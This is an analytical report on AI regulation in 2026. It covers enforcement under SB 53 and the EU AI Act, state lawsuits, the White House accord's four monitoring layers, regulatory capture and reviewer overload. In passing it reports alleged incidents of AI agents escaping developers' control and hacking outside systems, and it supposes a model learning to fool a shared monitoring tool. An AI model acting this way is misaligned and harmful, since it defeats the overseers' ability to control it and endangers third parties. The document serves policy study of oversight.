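In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed that a regulator should usually begin with persuasion, escalate only if the company doesn't cooperate, and de-escalate if it starts to. Their best-known version of this approach has six steps: persuasion, a warning letter, a civil penalty, a criminal penalty, suspension of the company's licence and, finally, revocation. They drew the steps as a pyramid because they expected most cases to end near the bottom.

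Ayres and Braithwaite argued that companies break rules for different reasons. Some make mistakes and will correct them when told, and a fine may only make them defensive. Others will exploit a regulator that never does more than ask. The regulator often can't tell in advance which kind it faces, but it can find out by asking politely and seeing whether the company complies.

Persuasion works better when companies know that the regulator can also punish them. But a regulator that can only send a letter or close the company will rarely close it, so intermediate penalties matter too.

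The EU has most of these steps, from informal talks to fines and withdrawal of the model. SB 53 has a fine near the bottom of the pyramid and nothing above it. The federal government showed in 2026 that it could cut off public access to Anthropic's Fable model, but it has no graduated penalties for a developer that files a misleading report, because no federal statute requires the report.

Gradual escalation suits violations that recur and do limited damage, such as late or incomplete reports. It works less well for a dangerous release, because the first violation could cause irreversible harm before the regulator sends a warning letter. Ayres and Braithwaite's approach allows a regulator to start with tougher sanctions in serious cases, but the regulator has to recognise those cases early. After the Hugging Face hack, Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's negotiator on the AI Act, complained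 that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

### Enforcement by December 2026

By early December 2026, neither California nor the EU had announced a fine under its reporting rules for frontier developers. The laws in New York and Illinois had not yet taken effect. Officials had taken action against developers, but in the United States they relied mainly on older laws against deception and public nuisances.

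The EU was still using its milder enforcement measures. On 24 August, three weeks after gaining its powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission can fine a developer for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to these requests. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described recent incidents at AI companies as the first test of whether the EU would go further.

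The US Federal Trade Commission confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

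The Federal Trade Commission usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It has to obtain an order against the company, and can then seek penalties if the company breaks it. This can take years, but the penalties can be large. Facebook accepted such an order over privacy in 2012 and agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking it in 2019.

State attorneys general have moved faster. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, damages, an injunction and disgorgement (giving up the profits of the alleged wrongdoing) (PPC Land (2026)). Disgorgement would bring the case closer to the forfeiture condition, in which a smaller fine can deter. The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Altman personally liable, which addresses the problem of managers taking risks at shareholders' expense.

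Eight more states sued OpenAI in October under their consumer protection laws, accusing it of harming children and deceiving adults (Phillips, 2026, *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults*). They want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards for ChatGPT (Scripps News, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*). The suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). A settlement one hundredth that size would still be 180 times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation.

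Other states have so far tried persuasion. Fifteen of them jointly demanded transparency from OpenAI about the Hugging Face hack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

California's lawsuit of 16 November comes closest to the subject of the reporting laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models, missed signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it. The state also says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and accuses the company of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. The state has yet to prove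 these allegations. OpenAI said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it would continue to engage constructively with the attorney general (Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

The complaint's title page cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53, which did not require a report of the hack. The older laws also give the state more remedies. It can ask a court to order OpenAI to change how it tests models, and it can seek up to $2,500 per violation under the unfair competition law. If a court counted each misled customer as a violation, penalties for 20,000 customers could reach $50 million.

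SB 53 could still matter in such cases, because it makes developers publish claims that officials can later compare with the developers' conduct. Kumayama, Levi and colleagues warn in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* that the published frameworks may also be subject to California's general laws, including its ban on false advertising. A developer that exaggerates its safeguards might therefore face much larger penalties than SB 53 provides.

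The Midas Project's allegations remain the most direct test of SB 53. The group cannot sue under that law, so the missing risk tiers will lead to a penalty only if the attorney general decides to take action.

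## How several layers of monitoring work together

The White House accord of September 2026 contains no penalties. It relies instead on several layers of checks on the same conduct, so that one check can catch what another misses. Layers can reduce the share of missed problems to almost nothing, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason.

### The accord and its deadlines

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The accord covers AI in general, not only machines cleverer than people. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*.

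The signatories agreed that companies should set up four layers of controls and audits. The accord, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and asks companies to ensure that their models do not hack into systems. Mascellino reports that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

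The accord set no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines.

| Layer | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and use | Plan and timetable by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
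| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults | Formed by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing |
| Independent committee of directors | Receive reports from all the others and ensure that the company fixes any faults | Meeting to review compliance by 31 January 2027 |

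The companies made a weaker promise about the directors meeting. Each company "will aim to" have its committee meet by the January deadline, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The accord does not define an auditor, require companies to publish what their auditors find, or name an enforcer. The task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). In October it told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but it has no legal power of its own to make them. A company that publicly claimed to follow the accord but did not might still be sued for deception.

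### Arguments for and against the accord

Trump compared the accord to a constitution and called it "a form of protection" (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). His main argument was that the companies have a strong incentive to behave. "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake," he said, adding that they would police one another (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). If frontier models are so complex that it is very hard for anyone to come in and examine them, as Trump also said (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*), the outside auditors will find it hard too.

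House Speaker Mike Johnson said advances in technology had made an earlier set of congressional proposals obsolete. This is an argument for voluntary standards, which companies can revise faster than Congress can amend a law. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both called the accord a start, and its text says it may later "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Clayton may also let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards.

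Critics object that the companies are still in charge. Wheeler (2026) argues in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the accord lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) point out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of the promised steps or had promised them before.

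The accord could still improve safety if it made all six companies consistently do what only some had done before. How much it improved safety would depend on whether the four layers added anything to one another.

### The three lines model

The accord resembles a much older system for managing risk in banks and other large companies. The Institute of Internal Auditors set out the best-known version in 2013 as the "three lines of defense" and revised it in 2020 as the Three Lines Model.

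In a bank, for example, a trader is responsible for keeping each trade within the bank's limits. A risk department sets the limits and checks every day that traders keep to them. Internal auditors examine, perhaps once a year, whether the risk department's checks work. The auditors report to the directors so that the managers they criticise cannot easily silence them. Outside auditors and regulators provide further checks.

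The accord's internal controls combine the jobs of a bank's traders and risk department, and its internal team does roughly what a bank's internal auditors do. But the accord does not specify who can appoint or dismiss this team. If the manager responsible for the next release can do both, the team has less independence than a bank's internal auditors should have.

The three lines of defence model did not prevent the financial crisis of 2008. A British parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that it appeared to have given banks "a wholly misplaced sense of security". The commission found that responsibilities had become blurred, and that risk, compliance and audit staff lacked the status to challenge colleagues who brought in the money. Banks that came through the crisis well often used the same model, so it probably did not cause the failures, but a bank could formally have all three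 lines and still take ruinous risks.

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose that each of four monitoring layers catches 70% of problems. If the layers are independent, meaning that a problem missed by one is no more likely to be missed by another, the chance that all four miss a problem is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.8%. Together they would catch about 99% of problems.

Suppose that in 10% of cases all four layers rely on the same faulty information and so all miss the problem. In the other 90%, they work independently, as before. They then miss 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.0081, or about 10.7%, of problems, which is about 13 times the 0.81% they miss when they always work independently.

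A single fault can disable several layers at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. In 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to some cables. Cables for several of one reactor's emergency cooling systems ran close together, so the fire disabled all of those systems.

The table shows the share of problems that every layer misses, if each layer catches 70% whenever its information is sound.

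| Number of layers | Fully independent | Same faulty information in 2% of cases | Same faulty information in 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 10.8% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 4.6% | 12.4% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 2.8% | 10.7% |
| 8 | 0.007% | 2.0% | 10.0% |

When the layers share faulty information in 10% of cases, doubling their number from four to eight barely helps. Improving each layer doesn't help much either, because four layers that each caught 90% of problems would together still miss 10.0%. Reducing shared faulty information to 2% of cases would cut the proportion of problems missed by four unimproved layers to 2.8%. Even three layers would then miss fewer problems than any number of layers that share faulty information in 10% of cases.

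A company can't find this weakness by testing its layers one at a time. Suppose each layer catches 70% of all problems, counting those where the information is faulty. Tested alone, each would look as good as a fully independent layer. But four of them together would miss 10.2% of problems, compared with 0.8% for four independent layers.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing added software called MCAS to its 737 MAX to push the aircraft's nose down in certain conditions. The aircraft had two sensors for measuring the angle of its nose to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. Faulty readings from that sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. Two crashes, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people.

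Several groups might have caught the flaw before the aircraft entered service. Boeing's engineers analysed the system. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had authorised other Boeing employees to approve work on its behalf, and FAA staff oversaw those employees. Aviation authorities abroad then relied largely on the FAA's approval. There were formally four layers of review, but most of the information they used came from Boeing.

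Boeing's early safety analysis assumed that MCAS could move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees. After test flights, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. In 2020 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents describing the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft did not.

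In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation. Regulators' guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, and the pilot called the result catastrophic. A U.S. House committee found that some of the Boeing employees with delegated authority knew of the result and did not tell the FAA.

An international panel of aviation experts concluded in 2019 that the FAA would probably have examined MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, more closely if the agency's technical staff had fully understood it. This suggests that another reviewer with the same documents would have added little. Before the aircraft returned to service, the FAA and its European counterpart each ran their own test flights.

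Relying on a manufacturer's account often works. The FAA had delegated approvals to manufacturers' staff for decades, and flying became much safer during that time. Relying on the manufacturer is riskier when a design changes late and the manufacturer has a reason to play down the change. Boeing had such a reason with the 737, because it wanted to avoid expensive simulator training for pilots. AI developers change their models and safeguards far more often than Boeing changed the 737, and they also have reasons to avoid delay.

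### Sagan on redundant guards

Layers can also fail together when each has good information but relies on the others to use it. The political scientist Scott Sagan made this argument about nuclear security in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), after the September 2001 attacks led to calls for more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan pointed out that guards, unlike backup parts in a machine, know about one another, so each may watch less carefully.

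In August 2007, American airmen mistakenly loaded six cruise missiles with nuclear warheads onto a bomber in North Dakota and flew them to Louisiana. Several crews were required to check the missiles. One officer inspected only the missiles under one wing, which carried dummy warheads. Nobody noticed the error for about 36 hours. Each crew may have assumed that an earlier one had checked, although carelessness could also explain what happened.

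A small experiment supports Sagan's argument more directly. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), Dietlind Cymek and colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin asked 42 people to look for defects in images of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and half received boards that a robot had already inspected. Of the five defects that the robot had missed, people working alone found 4.2 on average and those working after the robot found 3.3. Both groups spent about the same time searching, so the second group seems to have looked without paying full attention.

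Those results correspond to catching 84% and 66% of defects. Four independent layers that each catch 84% would together miss 0.07% of defects. At 66% each, they would miss 1.3%, about 20 times as many. Slackening on this scale is serious, but four layers would still be much better than one. Shared faulty information is usually worse, because it sets a minimum miss rate that extra layers can't reduce.

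Sagan also warned that extra guards can create new dangers. If each guard has a 1% chance of secretly working for a thief, and one accomplice is enough, going from five guards to ten raises the chance of at least one accomplice from 4.9% to 9.6%. Every extra auditor with access to model weights is likewise another person who could steal them. People may also take bigger risks because they feel protected. A developer might release a model it would otherwise have held back because it assumes an auditor would have found any serious problem.

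### Shared information under the accord

Under the accord, both the internal team and the outside auditor assess whether the company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The directors receive reports from the staff who run the controls and from the people who check them. In the worst case, everything the directors learn comes from the company's own monitoring records.

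Suppose Tarn had signed the accord before its weapons test, which showed a gap of only four points because the model refused many of the questions. The internal team confirms that the staff followed the written procedure, and the auditor reads the team's report and agrees. The directors have three documents with the same figure, all based on one faulty test. The auditor would find the true gap only by rerunning the test with the refusals switched off, which the accord permits but does not require.

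Controls can also work as intended and still miss something they weren't designed to detect. If OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face, as California alleges, the victim was a better source than OpenAI's own monitoring. A committee of directors could ask to receive complaints from outsiders directly. It could also ask for records from the cloud companies whose computers a model has used, and require the auditor to run some tests of its own.

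The companies' regular meetings could leave them all with the same weakness. Common standards would help companies with poor controls, but if all six adopted the same monitoring tool, a model that learned to fool it could go unnoticed at any of them. Similarly, if they all hired the same auditor, it could overlook the same kind of fault at every company.

The accord gives directors another source of information by having the teams that run the controls report to a committee of directors. On the day the companies signed, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu (2026) recounts in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Under the accord, a similar warning could reach directors with the authority to overrule the executives. This works only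 if the people who issue the warnings belong to those teams and executives don't edit the reports first.

### Slackening under the accord

The accord does less to prevent people from slackening when they can rely on others' checks. An engineer who runs the controls knows that a team, an auditor and a committee will check the same work. Most of the directors are not specialists, so they have an obvious reason to accept the auditor's opinion. The auditor may in turn save time by accepting the internal team's work.

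The deadlines add to the difficulty. Companies must hire an auditor by the end of December, but they don't need minimum standards for their controls until a month later, and the auditor has no deadline to finish. A committee that meets in late January may therefore have no audit findings, and will have to judge the company's compliance largely on what management tells it. An auditor who starts work after the directors have said they are satisfied may find it harder to reach a different conclusion.

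Politicians can also become less vigilant. Trump opposes federal legislation on AI, and Duball describes the accord as a stopgap in the absence of such legislation. If members of Congress believe that four layers of monitoring inside each company are enough, they may see less need to create a layer outside the companies.

Companies can make it harder for people in each layer to shirk their duties by naming one person who is responsible for that layer's conclusions. They can also have the internal team and the auditor write down their findings before either sees the other's, and have both state what they tested and what they accepted on trust. This last step would also let the directors see if three reports relied on one test.

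A company could measure how often its layers of monitoring miss the same problems by planting faults. Suppose Tarn's directors secretly ask a specialist to plant 200 faults, and the internal team and the auditor each miss 30% of them. If their misses are independent, both will miss about 18 faults. If shared faulty information makes both miss 10% of the faults, and their other misses are independent, the number will be about 29. The specialist has to plant the faults in the model or its raw logs, because a fault added to a finished report would not test the monitoring that both the team and the auditor depend on.

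## Capture, box-ticking and overload

The companies that signed the White House accord could meet every deadline in it and still prevent very little harm. Overseers may come to serve the companies they oversee, a failure called capture. They may check that the right documents exist and ignore what the company does, or receive more material than they can examine. In all three cases, the developer still files its reports and the board still meets, so outsiders may notice nothing wrong.

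### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire the regulation that governs them and benefit from it most. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided who could run an American airline and had not approved a new major carrier since its creation in 1938.

Stigler argued that capture happens because each company has more at stake than any member of the public. Suppose a safety rule would cost each of five developers $100 million and benefit each of 300 million people by $3. The public would gain $900 million and the developers would lose $500 million, so the rule is worth having. But each developer would willingly spend a few million dollars to stop it, while nobody would spend an afternoon supporting it to gain $3. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) considers AI especially prone to capture because the technology changes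 quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and officials who know they lack expertise turn to the companies that have it.

This theory makes capture easy to allege, because any rule that a company likes can look like proof. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test. An accuser must say what the public interest required and show that policy moved away from it, towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused it.

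California's SB 53 meets only part of the test for capture. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the legislature dropped compulsory audits from the bill and cut the maximum fine after lobbying by the technology industry. The policy therefore changed in the way companies wanted. But Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, and the expert group he then convened emphasised transparency, so legislators might have settled for a weaker law anyway. People also disagree about whether compulsory audits would have served the public in 2025, when there were few qualified auditors.

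### How AI companies influence policy

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in early 2024 with AI policy experts from government, universities and civil society about how the industry influences American policy. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The table shows the channels of influence that came up most often.

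| Channel | Example | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Publishing a company safety policy that becomes the starting point for regulation | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings and dinners with officials | 13 |
| Influence on academics | Paying for laboratories or supplying computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts about how a model was trained | 9 |
| Status | Officials wanting to be seen with a famous chief executive | 7 |
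| Influence on the media | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events | 7 |

Most of the experts interviewed feared that AI companies would obtain weak rules or none. Stigler's followers usually worry about the opposite, that large companies will seek strict rules to keep out small rivals. Only three interviews covered this use of regulation, and one expert said the idea made no sense when a single training run costs a billion dollars.

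Most of the experts did not think American AI policy was already captured. The counts show how often the experts mentioned a channel, not how well it worked, and the interviews took place before any of the three state laws existed. SB 53 has since made company safety frameworks compulsory, as the experts who worried about agenda-setting might have predicted, but legislators also copy companies' ideas when the ideas are good.

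Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, searched 100 news articles about the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits for signs of capture. They found 249 cases that fitted one of 27 patterns. The most common kinds were arguments that regulation stifles innovation, and violations or contentious readings of existing law. Those are reasons for suspicion, but a company can argue against a rule or break one without capturing anyone. Few of the cases would meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture without evidence that policy had changed as a result.

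### Spending on the 2026 elections

Election spending is better evidence of intent, because the groups that spend the money say what they want. The largest, Leading the Future, is a network of political committees that opposes stricter regulation of AI. According to Citation Needed, which tracks the filings, it had raised $80.8 million and spent $37.6 million by autumn 2026. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the network had claimed more than $140 million in April. An affiliate that does not have to name its donors may account for some of the difference.

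The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave the network $25 million in early 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is also a donor (WYSU, 2026). An anonymous tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, attributes two committees to Meta, one holding $45 million and the other $20 million, but lists both as dormant.

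On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safety, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Public First Action wants states to keep their power over AI and favours transparency duties and whistleblower protection, whereas Leading the Future wants a single national framework (Texas Tribune, 2026). Anthropic may have mixed motives too. An expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that its competitors have to pay for the same precautions.

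An article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office reported that 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries. This record exaggerates the network's influence, because a group that wants allies in Congress will tend to back likely winners. The defeat of Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member who wrote one of the first state AI safety laws, may matter more. Leading the Future opposed him when he ran for Congress, as NOTUS reported, and he lost. He might have lost anyway in a crowded primary, but other legislators can now see that sponsoring such a law might hurt their chances of election. If this deters any of them from writing a bill, voting records won't show it.

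So far this spending has not led Congress to limit state AI laws. Congress twice rejected such limits in 2025, before most of the spending, and had still not passed any by early December 2026.

### Staff who change sides

People also move between developers, overseers and the institutes that advise both. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who now works at Anthropic, was one of the three leaders of the expert report that became the foundation for SB 53. He also helped to write *Trust but Verify*, which Singer and colleagues published in November 2026. By then, six of its 18 writers and advisers had changed employers. Besides Cuéllar, Dean Ball had joined OpenAI, one writer had joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and three others had gone to a grant-maker or a research institute. Nothing suggests that these moves affected the advice.

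Research on other regulators is mixed on whether the prospect of a private job makes officials more lenient. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners, who can please a future employer by approving its applications, granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But a 2015 study of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, led by Ed deHaan, mostly found that the prospect of a private job made them tougher, apparently because law firms value lawyers who win hard cases.

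Overseers also need people who understand the technology. Wei and colleagues call some industry participation inevitable and desirable for this reason. An office where nobody had ever trained a model would struggle to judge a report about a model that deceived its monitors. But former industry employees bring their old colleagues' assumptions along with their knowledge. *Both eyes open* (2023) warns of group-think about what the risks are, which an ethics rule can't forbid.

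Many governments make officials wait before joining a company they regulated. A two-year wait would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but some of the best candidates would refuse the government job. A similar wait for people coming from developers would do more damage, since their knowledge would be two years old when they started.

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the law professor Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, suggests that several private regulators compete for developers' business under government supervision, which would give officials several sources of information about the industry. Hadfield and Clark admit that private regulators might help their customers cheat, and that supervising them would need robust public funding. California has taken a step in this direction with SB 813, a 2026 law on independent organisations that verify the safety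 of AI models. Hadfield was one of four outside experts who advised the state on its next AI safety measures. The field is so small that the people who design defences against capture often have ties to developers.

An outsider can look for capture by comparing a draft rule with the final one. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee did this in 2006 for more than 30 American federal rules and almost 1,700 public comments. Agencies tended to change the rules in the direction businesses had asked for, but not in the direction other commenters wanted. Anyone could repeat this for AI rules if officials published their drafts, the comments and a list of their meetings. Companies might respond by lobbying officials at private dinners instead. Most of the experts in the study by Wei and colleagues doubted that disclosure alone would be enough.

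### When procedures become proof

Even an overseer that has not been captured can check the wrong thing. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting professor Michael Power argued that auditors had come to inspect organisations' systems of control more than the work itself. Checking a system is cheaper, and the organisation can help by producing records that are easy to check. Power called such audits "rituals of verification". An audit of this kind would have approved Tarn's weapons test, because the staff had followed the written procedure.

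Power's book is an interpretation and does not measure how often this happens. The sociologist Lauren Edelman found more systematic evidence in American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but said little about how employers should comply. Companies responded with equal-opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures. In 2011 Edelman and colleagues published a study of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. Employers had in effect helped to set the legal standard, because over those years judges became more likely to treat the existence of such procedures as evidence that an employer had not discriminated, without asking whether they worked.

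Some company procedures do work. In a 2006 study of 708 American workplaces, Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly found that diversity training did little to bring more women and Black people into management, while making a particular person or committee responsible for the outcome did much more. A judge who knew only that an employer had a diversity programme could not have known which of these approaches it used.

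### Whether safety frameworks change decisions

SB 53 starts roughly where Edelman's judges ended up, because the state judges a developer largely by whether it followed its own framework.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 on whether frameworks affect developers' conduct is mixed. OpenAI could explain on the day of a release what an ambiguous sentence in its framework meant, and it later released models without assigning the risk tiers it had promised. Anthropic dropped its framework's central pledge. But several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that a model had crossed one of their thresholds. Safeguards cost money and annoy customers, so a framework that existed only for show would not have led to them. Frameworks seem to affect conduct most when they include a specific threshold and a specific response.

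It therefore helps outsiders to know how often a procedure has changed a decision. A review may have approved 40 releases out of 40 because the models were excellent, but its record would look the same if nobody had read the files. OpenAI's safety committee won't say whether it has ever held back a release.

A long run of zeros in reports should also arouse suspicion. In 2025, Californian state agencies all filled in the form and reported that they used no high-risk automated systems. A year later they reported six, including some they had failed to report the first time (Johnson, 2026, *California admits using high-risk AI*). These were government agencies, not developers, but SB 53's first annual summary of incidents could contain a similar zero.

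Outside assessments can also become a formality if readers have no way to check them. In November 2026 the evaluator METR published its findings on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR discloses this at the top of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still have to take the conclusions largely on trust, but the disclosure lets them judge how much.

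California may rely less on standards that companies write. On 18 November the state proposed setting baseline standards itself and requiring independent tests throughout a model's training, development and use (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the next governor and the legislature will decide.

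AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point because detailed state standards would soon go out of date. The state could reduce this problem by setting a required result and letting companies choose the method. Tarn's limit of ten points, for instance, would outlast a list of approved laboratory tasks. But the state would then need people who could measure the result.

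### Enough staff to read, too few to check

Governments publish little about how many people deal with AI reports. In 2025 California's Department of Justice estimated that it would need eight staff and $2 million a year to review incident reports and enforce SB 53 (California Senate Rules Committee, 2025). A developer at the law's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue takes in $2 million in about a day and a half. The estimate seems to date from an earlier draft of the bill, because the final law sends incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services. That office had 533 positions in emergency management in March 2026 (California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review, 2026), but the state's budget papers give no staffing figure for AI.

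Suppose ten large developers each release six models a year, with a 200-page report on each, for a total of 12,000 pages. At ten pages an hour, one official could read them all in 1,200 hours, about two-thirds of a working year. A team of eight could easily read these reports and the confidential quarterly summaries.

Checking the reports is much harder. If it takes three specialists four weeks to repeat the main tests behind one report, 60 reports would take 720 person-weeks, or a year's work for 16 people. The Department of Justice planned to hire lawyers, analysts, computer specialists and legal secretaries, not people who test frontier models. Its $2 million would pay for two of the cheapest level 2 audits that Brundage and colleagues describe. The EU's evaluation unit, with 36 staff, could do more, but would still have to choose which claims to check.

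Companies can also overload an overseer on purpose. The law professor Wendy Wagner argued in 2010 that American administrative law lets companies send agencies as much material as they like and gives the companies little reason to be brief. Officials and public-interest groups run out of time, and no one challenges the companies' version. Only one of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed mentioned this tactic in AI policy. The tactic may become more common now that a model can write a 200-page report for almost nothing.

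An overseer could limit the length of reports or require a standard form, but companies might cut important details to fit. California's November proposals would add to the workload by expanding incident reporting. The state alleges that OpenAI alone lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each incident took an analyst a week to examine, these incidents would occupy nearly two people for a year.

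Outsiders could detect overload if overseers published how many reports they received and how many led them to ask the developer a question. If none did, either the reports left nothing to ask about or the overseers did not examine them closely.

### Reporting intervals and the pace of AI

Reports can also be out of date by the time anyone reads them. METR estimates that the length of software tasks AI models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 20 November 2026). Task length is the time a skilled person would need, and a model's limit is the length at which it succeeds half the time. The best public models have reached about 27 hours. The table shows how much task length would grow over each reporting interval if the trend continued.

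| Interval | Duty | Growth in task length | From 27 hours to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | Incident report in California | 1.1 times | 30 hours |
| 3 months | Summary of risks from internal use | 1.8 times | 48 hours |
| 6 months | Updated model report under the EU code | 3.2 times | 86 hours |
| 12 months | Review of a developer's safety framework | 10 times | 272 hours |

A framework written for models that can do three days' work could therefore still apply unrevised to models that can do nearly seven weeks' work. California's definitions may lag further behind, because only the legislature can change them.

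The doubling time of METR's time horizon is more certain than the horizon's length in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every assumption tested. A 10% change would put growth over a year between 8 and 13 times. The length in hours could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

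Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. Using the companies' own data, Naam calculates that METR-style estimates of the length of tasks models complete 80% of the time are 33 times what OpenAI sees internally and 41 times what Google sees. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October. If Naam is right, an annual review is less out of date than the table suggests. Danger also doesn't rise in step with task length. A model might gain a new way to deceive its monitors in a single week, or go a year without getting any better at designing weapons.

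Regulators could tie reports to changes in the models instead of to the calendar. If a developer had to report whenever the length of the tasks its best model could complete doubled, it would currently file about three times a year, slightly less often than it files quarterly summaries. Reports would become more or less frequent as progress sped up or slowed down. But developers would have to agree on how to measure task length, and each would have a reason to prefer the test on which its models improved least.

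### AI tools for reading reports

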